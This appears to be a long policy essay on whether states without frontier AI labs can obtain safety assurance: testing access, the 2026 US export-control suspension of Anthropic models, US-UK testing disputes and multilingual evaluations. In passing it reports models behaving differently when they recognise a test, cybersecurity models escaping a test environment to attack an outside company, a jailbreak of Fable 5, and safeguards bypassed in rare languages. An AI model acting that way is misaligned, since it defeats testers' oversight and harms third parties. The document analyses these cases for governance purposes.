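# Can an international body secure fair access to frontier AI safety assurance for states without frontier labs?

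## What is safety assurance, and what would a state without a frontier lab need?

AI safety assurance means justified confidence that a model's risks are known and kept within stated limits, based on evidence that someone other than the developer can check. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside scrutiny of AI companies should produce "justified confidence" even among people who strongly distrust those companies. Most governments cannot apply that standard, because the companies that build the most capable models are in a few countries and largely decide for themselves who may examine them.

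Those models are general-purpose software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering questions about virology. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Brundage and colleagues include models up to a year behind the best, so a model can drop off the frontier without changing. A company that develops frontier models is a frontier lab. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and reports that 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. These two countries are the main host states, meaning states with legal power over a frontier lab because it is based there. Every other country is a state without a frontier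 lab. Some of these states are rich and run a strong AI security institute (a government body that tests advanced models), while others have no testers.

### How a model built abroad does harm at home

Cyberattacks are the clearest route for harm. The International Monetary Fund's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) describes how banks everywhere run on the same software, cloud services and payment networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected users in spring 2026, could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with a model like that can hit many banks at once, including banks that have never bought anything from the lab that built it.

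The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, describes rapid gains in AI cyber capabilities in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute maintains a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Models from the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, and a few months later the newest models finished it. Defenders used to have weeks between the discovery of a flaw and its widespread exploitation. The ESRB expects that time to shrink to hours, partly because attackers can use a published fix to work out the flaw it repairs.

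Biological misuse can cause harm that physically spreads across borders. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Another risk is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this. Later that year, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), OpenAI's new cybersecurity models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, an online library for AI developers. The incident fell well short of full loss of control, but it did affect an outside company.

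A model can also do harm by failing or becoming unavailable. Many applications in health care, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, so one fault can spread through all of them. Access can also be cut off when the model itself works properly. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reports that a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend two models for every customer in June 2026. A hospital that relied on one of them for triage would have needed a replacement immediately.

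### From threshold to incident

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that emerging practice often departs from established risk management. Even so, safety assurance follows a recognisable order.

Safety assurance begins with choosing a risk and a threshold. Analysts trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, for example by giving a novice instructions for making a pathogen, and ask which step the model would make easier. The threshold is the capability level at which the developer must take some further measure, an arrangement known as an if-then commitment. Labs normally set their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests models, lists twelve developers with published policies. These policies do not share a scale. In the versions that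 Bengio and colleagues compared, "High" risk means extra safeguards at OpenAI and no release at Meta. An outside state can read the policies but usually not the detailed threat models behind them, some of which labs withhold to avoid instructing criminals. The US government's threshold for previewing new models is classified.

Testers also need access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into three parts: the model itself, information about how the lab built and guarded it, and time. Access to the model may be black-box, limited to its inputs and outputs, or white-box, which lets testers examine its internals. Time is often the scarcest of the three. Britain's institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lab decides who gets access,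 subject to any limits the host state sets. In 2026 The Straits Times reported that the host state had first discouraged and then permitted early access for Britain. A state with no agreement can test the model only once it is on sale, as any customer can.

Evaluations come next. These are structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Testers use fixed question sets, simulated tasks such as the 32-step attack, and red-teaming, in which people improvise as adversaries. The lab runs most of these tests, and a few institutes and private firms run others. An outside state sees only the scores that someone chooses to publish. Bengio and colleagues advise caution about the scores because models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently, and because a red team that finds nothing may have lacked time or access.

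Capability tests measure what a model could do for a determined user, and separate safeguard tests measure how hard that user would have to work to get past its refusals and filters. Outside testers have already helped strengthen safeguards. CEPA reports that Britain's institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. Countries with less common languages have a further reason to worry, because prompts in a language rare in the training data can sometimes get past safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues note. Testers in London or San Francisco seem unlikely to devote much of their limited time to those languages.

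Labs usually publish a "system card" that describes the model and summarises the tests. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Outsiders sometimes do better. Britain's institute, for example, published its own evaluation of Mythos within a week.

The lab decides whether to release a model, and this is probably the weakest point in the whole sequence. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. Even if the evidence is excellent, the company that profits from the launch is the one weighing it. Britain's institute cannot overrule a lab. The EU's AI Office has published legal powers to demand information and conduct evaluations. Most states have weaker powers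 or none, and learn of the decision when the lab announces it.

Somebody has to watch for incidents after release, because assurance goes out of date. Labs keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues think a finding that was accurate may become misleading within days or weeks. The lab can see how people use its model. A Californian law and an EU code of practice now provide for incident reporting, but this helps the authorities in those places first, and supervisors elsewhere may well learn of incidents from the news.

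### Five kinds of access, and five banks

Governments that ask for "access" to frontier AI often mean different things. RUSI separates access for governments, for independent evaluators and for defenders who use models to repair their own systems. For a state without a lab, it is more useful to distinguish five kinds: seeing results, running its own tests on the model, using a restricted model for defence, receiving incident warnings, and having a say in thresholds and release.

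A hypothetical small state has five banks, which all rent the same foreign model to answer customers, screen payments for fraud and maintain old code. Its bank supervisor has a few computer-security staff, and the state has no AI institute. Real authorities have similar worries. The governor of Cyprus's central bank warned in November 2026 that cyberattacks threaten financial stability and that AI is adding to the danger, as Cyprus Mail reported in *CBC governor warns that cyberattacks threaten global financial stability* (2026). The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) counts only one leading AI provider to the EU's financial sector that is headquartered in the EU. In the mildest of its three hypothetical scenarios, criminals use frontier models to attack smaller institutions, and one bank has to be wound up or rescued.

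If the supervisor could see test results, it would know early that a new model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Without access to the model itself, it could then order the banks to patch faster and take exposed systems off the internet. In July 2026 the European Central Bank gave eurozone banks until the end of October to file plans against AI-enabled attacks, even though the same banks had no access to the restricted models (Cyprus Mail, *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats*, 2026). The supervisor would not learn from foreign test results how the model handles the local language or payment system.

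Local testing would fill that gap by evaluating the model itself in the languages, institutions and uses of the country where it will operate. The supervisor might discover that the fraud screen blocks honest payments from one region, or that the model refuses to write a scam script in English but writes it in the national language. The supervisor would need skilled staff and, to test anything beyond the commercial product, the lab's consent. Even excellent local testing would not fix security holes in the banks' own servers.

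Defensive use means finding and fixing security weaknesses. In May 2026 large US banks with early access to Mythos were racing to fix dozens of weaknesses it had found, while a board member of the European Central Bank said that euro area banks had no access, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). For the five banks, this would be the most tangible gain, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks, partly because the provider can switch the model off. The ESRB also doubts that existing procedures can cope with a large number of serious flaws that each need their own assessment, and it expects smaller institutions to bear a disproportionate share of the cost.

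Warnings are easier to arrange because nobody in the country needs access to an unreleased model. Suppose a lab discovers that criminals have broken its safeguards, or that an update has ruined the banks' fraud screen. If the supervisor hears within the hour, rather than a week later, the banks still have time to isolate a system or put staff back on the payments desk. But somebody abroad has to notice the incident and have a duty to report it.

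A say over thresholds and release would let the state object before a lab acts. It could argue that the lab's threshold for cyber risk is set for well-defended targets, while the IMF expects attackers to seek out regions with weaker defences. It could ask the lab to hold a model back until the maintainers of shared software have fixed its flaws, or to give banks notice before withdrawing a model. There is currently no process for the state to join, because no one outside the labs has an established way to check release decisions.

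A state can have one of the five kinds of access without the others, mostly because each carries a different risk for whoever grants it. Publishing a result can embarrass a lab, a restricted model could be used as a weapon in the wrong hands, and sharing a decision means losing some control over it. Britain's institute, for example, tested Mythos before any other foreign body, yet Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* describes British banks as having only restricted access to the same model, which the government's own AI adviser called a wake-up call.

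Permission to use a model provides little assurance about its safety. The five banks already pay for access every month, and it shows them how one version of the product behaves for ordinary customers. Charnock and colleagues point out that a commercial product's guardrails can hide what the model is capable of without them, and that query limits may prevent a tester from gathering enough runs to conclude anything. Even a bank that uses the restricted defensive model to search its own code learns more about that code than about the model.

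A fair objection is that the five banks should fix their passwords first. RUSI worries that attention to frontier models distracts from basic authentication and resistance to phishing, and the IMF puts much of its emphasis on containing breaches and recovering from them. A poor state that can afford only one more salary may well do better to hire a security engineer than a model evaluator. But the supervisor still needs to know what the models can do in order to decide how fast to move and how much to make the banks spend. Better passwords also won't show whether a fraud screen works or protect anyone from a pathogen.

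### The question

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. It is an open question whether such a body could secure fair access to assurance for states without frontier labs, and the answer depends on two tests.

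The body would have to obtain the evidence and distribute it fairly. To obtain it, the body would need deep enough access, enough information and enough time, and it would need them again whenever a model changed. Labs may refuse to provide these, and host states may forbid it. For the supervisor with five banks, fair distribution means getting a usable result while it still matters, hearing of incidents in time to act, and having some standing to object.

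Meeting both tests is much harder than meeting either one, because a precise account of how a safeguard fails also shows how to defeat it. Each additional government that receives such accounts gives a lab another reason to withhold details. A body could get excellent evidence by serving a few trusted governments, or treat every state alike by circulating what the labs already publish.

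## Which states can test frontier models now, and who decides?

In 2026 the governments of the United States and Britain tested leading American models before release. Britain could do so only while the labs and Washington were willing, and for part of the autumn they were not. The European Union has stronger legal powers than either country's institute. Almost all other countries have to wait until a model is released, and most have no institute to test it.

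The year's disputes over "access" mixed up permission to use a model with permission to test it. Within six months, Britain had permission to test without permission to use, and also the reverse.

### The institutes

CEPA names ten founding members of the Network, which has linked government AI institutes since 2024: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, bringing the total to thirteen countries and the EU. The United Nations has 193 members, so about 180 have no institute of their own, and roughly 155 of those are not covered by the EU's AI Office either. These figures are approximate, but no plausible correction would change them much. CEPA's list omits India, which announced an institute in 2025, and *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh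 and Camilleri, 2026) counts only ten countries besides Britain. Kenya is the only African country on CEPA's list, and Brazil is the only Latin American one.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, is probably the strongest tester among them. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA, and has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to see models before deployment. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It has hired from DeepMind and other leading labs, although it pays less than the private sector. Several other institutes, including the American one, run tests on its free software, Inspect. But it has no legal right to access any of the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it relies on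 the labs' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also depends on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, calls that too little to assess models systematically, and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. If Bloomberg is right about Britain's funding, the institute in London has more money than any other for examining American models. Washington influences those models mainly through its legal power over the companies, and only slightly through CAISI's tests.

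The EU's AI Office is backed by a statute, unlike both of these bodies. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets it request information and documents from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers can read these powers in advance, which RUSI regards as the main difference from the American arrangements. Even so, RUSI reports that labs are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but does not define the phrase, which leaves room for dispute. Britain's institute may get access more easily because it cannot penalise developers for what it finds. An international tester with enforcement powers might therefore meet the same reluctance as the AI Office.

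Elsewhere, having an institute guarantees very little. According to CEPA, Britain's was the only foreign institute that got to evaluate Mythos in the spring, so belonging to the Network did not help testers in Japan, Canada or Kenya. They can still do a good deal of local testing on commercial products and on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public), which they can run on their own computers, but they get no early view of the models that worry governments most. China is different because Chinese law applies to its labs, whatever its institute can demand.

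### Mythos and the first look

Labs have restricted access to their models for years. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in stages and shared versions with selected partners. According to RUSI, OpenAI's policy director at the time, Jack Clark, was worried about disinformation. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which similarly restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 because of what the model could do in a cyberattack.

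Anthropic limited the preview of Mythos to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, through Project Glasswing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the model had by then identified thousands of software vulnerabilities. The US National Security Agency was already using it while the public could not, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans for a government*. Most Glasswing members, often called "testers" in news reports, were using Mythos to test their own software, and very few bodies had the job of testing Mythos itself. At this stage Anthropic decided who got either kind of access.

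The US government soon wanted a larger part in the decision. The Decoder attributes the change to Mythos, growing public concern about AI, and the departure of the president's AI adviser, David Sacks. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers can choose to show the government a "covered" model before they give it to any other "trusted partner". Officials use a classified threshold to decide which models are covered.

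The government's head start can last up to 30 days. A draft from May allowed up to 90, which some people in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cybersecurity review needs or just the period that could be negotiated. The drafting history suggests the latter. The arrangement is voluntary, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements.

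Under the order, American agencies test a model first, and trusted partners then receive it early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. A foreign institute can at best get access after the agencies. Even Britain's institute has had less than a week to test, so a month's delay could easily use up all the time a foreign tester might have had before release.

On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos, partly to make amends to European organisations it had left out, but the wider access did not last long.

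### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. The US government, Britain's institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic's teams attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

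Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

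The trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, most of them its own or OpenAI's, so others could at least check the claim.

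The way the government decided is more troubling than the jailbreak. Sexton writes that Amazon's warning went to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. American testers had examined the safeguards before launch, but other officials withdrew the model because of one report. If officials gave so little weight to their own government's testing, they were unlikely to give more to Britain's. Taken literally, the order ended foreign institutes' access for testing as well as foreign users' access, because the institutes' staff are mostly foreign nationals.

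Two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they still had the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Constantin concludes that the export rule, not merit, explains who kept the model. Two companies are a small sample, but it is hard to think of a merit-based reason to cut off ENISA. The agency exists to help protect networks, so it mainly lost a tool for defence. The AI Office's powers were little help, because a right to evaluate a model for safety does not include a right to use it to defend Europe's networks.

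The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France in the same week and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, as Stan (2026) reports in *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates*. China did not attend, and on the day the summit ended its top diplomat invited all countries to join a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation. European leaders met Trump and the heads of the labs, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive and that nothing conclusive came of the meeting. The proposed access seems to have been for using the models rather than testing them. A trusted partner might obtain a model for its banks and power companies and still have no right to test it or to see what American testers had found.

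The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply the model to some "trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The South China Morning Post (2026) reports in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* that the list of partners had more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of the largest US firms. The decision allowed these partners to use the model but gave foreign testers no access.

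OpenAI announced on the same day that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only a small group of vetted partners would get it, and OpenAI had given the authorities their details. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had needed an export order to stop Anthropic two weeks earlier, and OpenAI had seen this happen before it agreed to the request.

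Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed access for the other Glasswing partners, domestic and foreign.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that, under the truce, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic's own announcement went much further. American agencies would get expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff would work alongside the evaluators. The agencies would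 also hear quickly about serious jailbreaks, see the company's threat reports before publication, and receive computing power for their tests.

Foreign customers regained access to the product, and the US government ended up much better equipped to test the next one. Anthropic said it hoped this might be the start of a template for global coordination, but no other government has a role in the commitments.

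By mid-July, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. In early August, officials met technology leaders to settle a security review of models before release, as TechCentral.ie reported in *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The review would apply only to closed models, which developers keep under tight control, and it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details.

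### Britain loses its place

Herbie Bradley, who helped set up Britain's institute, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. The partnership broke down for a while in September.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, restricts direct access to vetted users and mentions outside testing by METR. Britain's safety testing institute had not tested the model. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had the model so far and that it was working with the government to add others. METR, a private body in California, could therefore examine a model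 that an allied government could not, and competence is unlikely to explain the difference.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered that week's new models. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day.

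The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the labs shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official added that the models came from American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems inconsistent with events in June, when the British had worked on Fable 5 for weeks before its launch. Perhaps the policy had always been that Washington went first, and until September the British still had enough time to test before launch.

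The request did not stop British customers from using the models the labs had just launched. The reverse had been true in the spring, when Britain's institute tested Mythos while British banks had only restricted access to it. A count of countries "with access" would have included Britain both times without showing what it lacked.

The administration then reversed its decision, as the Telegraph reported on 11 October and the Straits Times a day later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first reports to the restoration of access. For Anthropic's most powerful models, the interruption may have been closer to six weeks, if it began with Mythos 5.1. As before, American labs may choose whether to share models with the institute early.

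Britain is about as well placed to test frontier models as a country can be without controlling a leading lab. It has expert staff, an intelligence alliance with the United States and the trust of the companies. DeepMind is also based in London, although Google owns it. Yet one White House office could suspend Britain's early testing with a request, and Britain had no legal claim with which to contest the request.

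A British law requiring labs to submit their models for testing would be of limited help. If Washington forbade an American company to comply, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments, and it would probably obey Washington, which had switched off Fable 5. The EU's powers could run into the same conflict, because a right to evaluate a model is much less useful when another government can order the developer to withhold it.

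The autumn can also be read more hopefully, because Britain regained access after seventeen days, a short time in diplomacy. The administration has not explained why it gave way, but it helps that Britain is an ally whose testers find real weaknesses and whose software the US institute uses. Few other governments can offer as much. If Kenya's institute lost access, it is not obvious that anyone in Washington would feel the loss.

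Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that Britain's institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help build a trustworthy domestic industry of private testing firms. They also want research on identifying AI agents and tracing what they do, and think the institute could be an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. These are sensible precautions, and other countries would benefit from the research, but none of this would reveal what an unreleased model can do.

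### The case for secrecy, and for published rules

There are good reasons to restrict access to some of these models. A Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post attributes the administration's approach to a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries might misuse them. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Giving defenders a few weeks' head start with such a model is sensible, and each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

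Even critics of the administration accept much of this. RUSI sees reasonable arguments for tiered access, in which different users get different versions of a model. A lab can vet experts, give them a version without guardrails and control the environment they work in. Sexton calls American decisions opaque and ad hoc, but would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure new models first and have the intelligence agencies consulted on every release.

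Restricting access to the best models is a limited defence, because attackers do not always need them. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model, with custom software built around it, to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

The security argument also justifies limits on use much better than limits on testing. An institute needs a model only for a small team of vetted staff, whereas Glasswing gave one to some 200 organisations. In cybersecurity, though, testing and use overlap. Testers need a version of Mythos without safeguards to find out what it can do without them, and a foreign government that holds that version could also use it as a weapon. An American official could reasonably want US networks patched before even a friendly government receives it. That reasoning is far less persuasive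 for the ordinary versions of Opus 5.5 and the GPT-6 models, which the labs have already released to customers.

RUSI mainly objects to how officials and companies decide who gets access. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those given less access. The American threshold and the list of partners are both secret. In RUSI's view, terms like "trusted partner" and "preview access" can serve as political labels when they should be technical descriptions of access.

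Secrecy also weakens the labs. With no common standard, each company negotiates with the government alone, and a company the government has already labeled a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, is poorly placed to refuse its requests. A lab may also not want to refuse, because being a trusted partner is worth money. Sexton observes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's but was treated very differently, and asks whether officials were inclined to punish Anthropic after its quarrel with the Department of War. There is no proof that they were, though the administration cannot easily rule it out without published criteria.

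Some of the secrecy is defensible. An adversary could learn from an exact threshold which abilities American agencies fear most, or a lab could use it to build a model that falls just below it. Neither worry applies to rules about who may ask for access, how long a review may take, what reasons officials must give for a refusal and who hears an appeal. RUSI accepts that governments will classify some of the material and asks them to publish at least part of the framework. It also acknowledges that standards bodies work slowly, so it proposes minimum disclosure now and formal standards later.

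That would be a modest reform, and it would not give any more countries a model to test. It would still have some value for the supervisor with five banks, who might accept a place in the queue behind American power companies and British testers. Nobody can currently tell that supervisor how to qualify for a place or where to apply.

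## Can a state rely on safety tests made in another country?

The supervisor with five banks cannot get early access to a new model, but may not need it. If competent testers in London or Washington have already examined the model and published their findings, a small state could read the report and spend its money on something else. How well this works depends mostly on what the testers measured.

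### The case for using other people's results

A model's abilities come mainly from its trained parameters, which are the same in every country. A model that can break into a simulated company network in London can also do it in Nicosia or Nairobi, and criminals anywhere can use it in English. The supervisor therefore loses very little by accepting Britain's finding that the newest models can finish its simulated 32-step attack. Repeating the test at home would be expensive and would teach the banks almost nothing.

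Some people call safety testing a global public good because any number of states can use a published result at once. But producing the result is expensive. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias that the Partnership on AI published in February 2026, gives the example of a Stanford framework that compared 30 models. The comparison cost about $38,000 in fees for the closed models and took an estimated 19,500 hours of processor time to run the open ones. If each of the roughly 180 countries without an institute repeated the comparison, together they would spend nearly $7 million on fees alone and all get much the same answer.

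A state can rely on bad news from abroad more safely than on good news. One honest demonstration is enough to establish that a model can do something dangerous. To establish that it can't, testers have to be confident that they got the best out of it, a job they call capability elicitation. The Network warns in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that without effective elicitation a test may significantly misjudge what a model can do. Testing only in English is one way to go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, points out in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages, so English tests may understate what a model can draw on. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

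Even a sound capability result doesn't show how much danger the model adds in a given country. The Forum wants testers to measure "uplift", meaning how far the model takes a user beyond what that person could have done anyway. Uplift varies from place to place. In a country with weak controls on biological materials, an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere might be a real help to an attacker. The Forum also recommends a separate baseline for each language, reflecting what a person could find by searching the web in that language. A state can therefore use another country's finding that a model gives expert advice on pathogens, but it has to assess for itself who could act on that advice.

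### What happens in other languages

The Network has published three joint tests, which are probably the best public evidence on whether safety results carry over from one language to another. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial of one model, mainly to learn how countries could test together.

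*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that Singapore led in early 2025. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Institutes in other countries helped translate more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the models' safeguards. People at the institutes then judged whether each response was acceptable.

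On average, one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Most languages scored below English, but all were within about 10 to 15% of it. This is somewhat reassuring for a state that relies on foreign tests, because it suggests that a model with decent safeguards in English will usually keep at least some of them in Korean or Malay.

The differences within individual categories were larger than those in the averages, though. Protection against deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards was the weakest of the five categories. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of those attempts. Japan and South Korea are rich countries with a great deal of text online, so the problem is not limited to small languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points within a category. On privacy,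 both models did worse in English than in other languages. English scored about 8% below the best language for one model and 14% below it for the other. A supervisor therefore could not estimate a model's score in another language by subtracting a standard amount from its English score.

These figures are weak evidence about the models that the five banks rent, because both test models date from 2024, Singapore ran most of the tests only once, and few people checked each language. Vij and colleagues were mainly interested in how to do such tests, and their most useful finding is about grading. Large evaluations produce far more responses than people can read, so testers often have another AI model grade them. In this exercise, the AI grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often,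 they disagreed because the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI grader accepted the response because of the warning. An institute that used the same grader in twenty languages without human checks could easily report failures as passes.

The Network's third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two agents handled about 160 tasks involving fraud or the leaking of sensitive information, in nine languages. To pass, an agent had to behave both safely and competently. One agent passed 46% of the time on average, and the other passed 23%. Both results were lower than the result for the worst category in the earlier test of conversation, though the models and tasks were different.

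The agents did slightly better in English overall, but only one did clearly better, and there was no consistent pattern across languages and risks. Many of the failures were also due to incompetence. In English, the agents failed roughly 30% of the harmless tasks, and some of the translated tools did not work properly. The test is therefore weak evidence that agents are more dangerous in less common languages, and much stronger evidence that nobody can yet measure the difference reliably. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. Both were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

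Newer research suggests that safeguards are weaker in languages with little training data. The Forum cites *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) and a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues as evidence that safety training can weaken outside English. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, reached a similar view in November 2026. According to a summary on the UN Innovation Network's website, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages and safeguards that users can bypass more easily in some of them. However, the joint tests also found cases where English did worse.

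Researchers also do not know which part of the product fails. The Forum says the weakness could lie in the model, in the separate filters a company puts around it, or in both. If the filters are at fault, two banks that rent the same model through different products may have different levels of protection. A foreign test of the model alone would miss this difference. The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

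Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages spoken. Tests for weapons and advanced cyber risks are especially concentrated in English. The Forum suggests full testing in a set of priority languages, basic testing in some others and a minimum standard for the rest. It wants wider coverage for tests of deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose a language that few customers use. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to care, since if Kenyan testers find a weakness in a model's safeguards in Kiswahili, it also affects British banks that use the model.

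### A language is not a country

Translating a safety test solves only part of the problem, because what counts as harm also depends on local law and customs. When the Canadian institute tested in Cantonese for the Network, its staff translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Vij and colleagues report that, under those standards, some prompts about malicious use no longer worked as tests.

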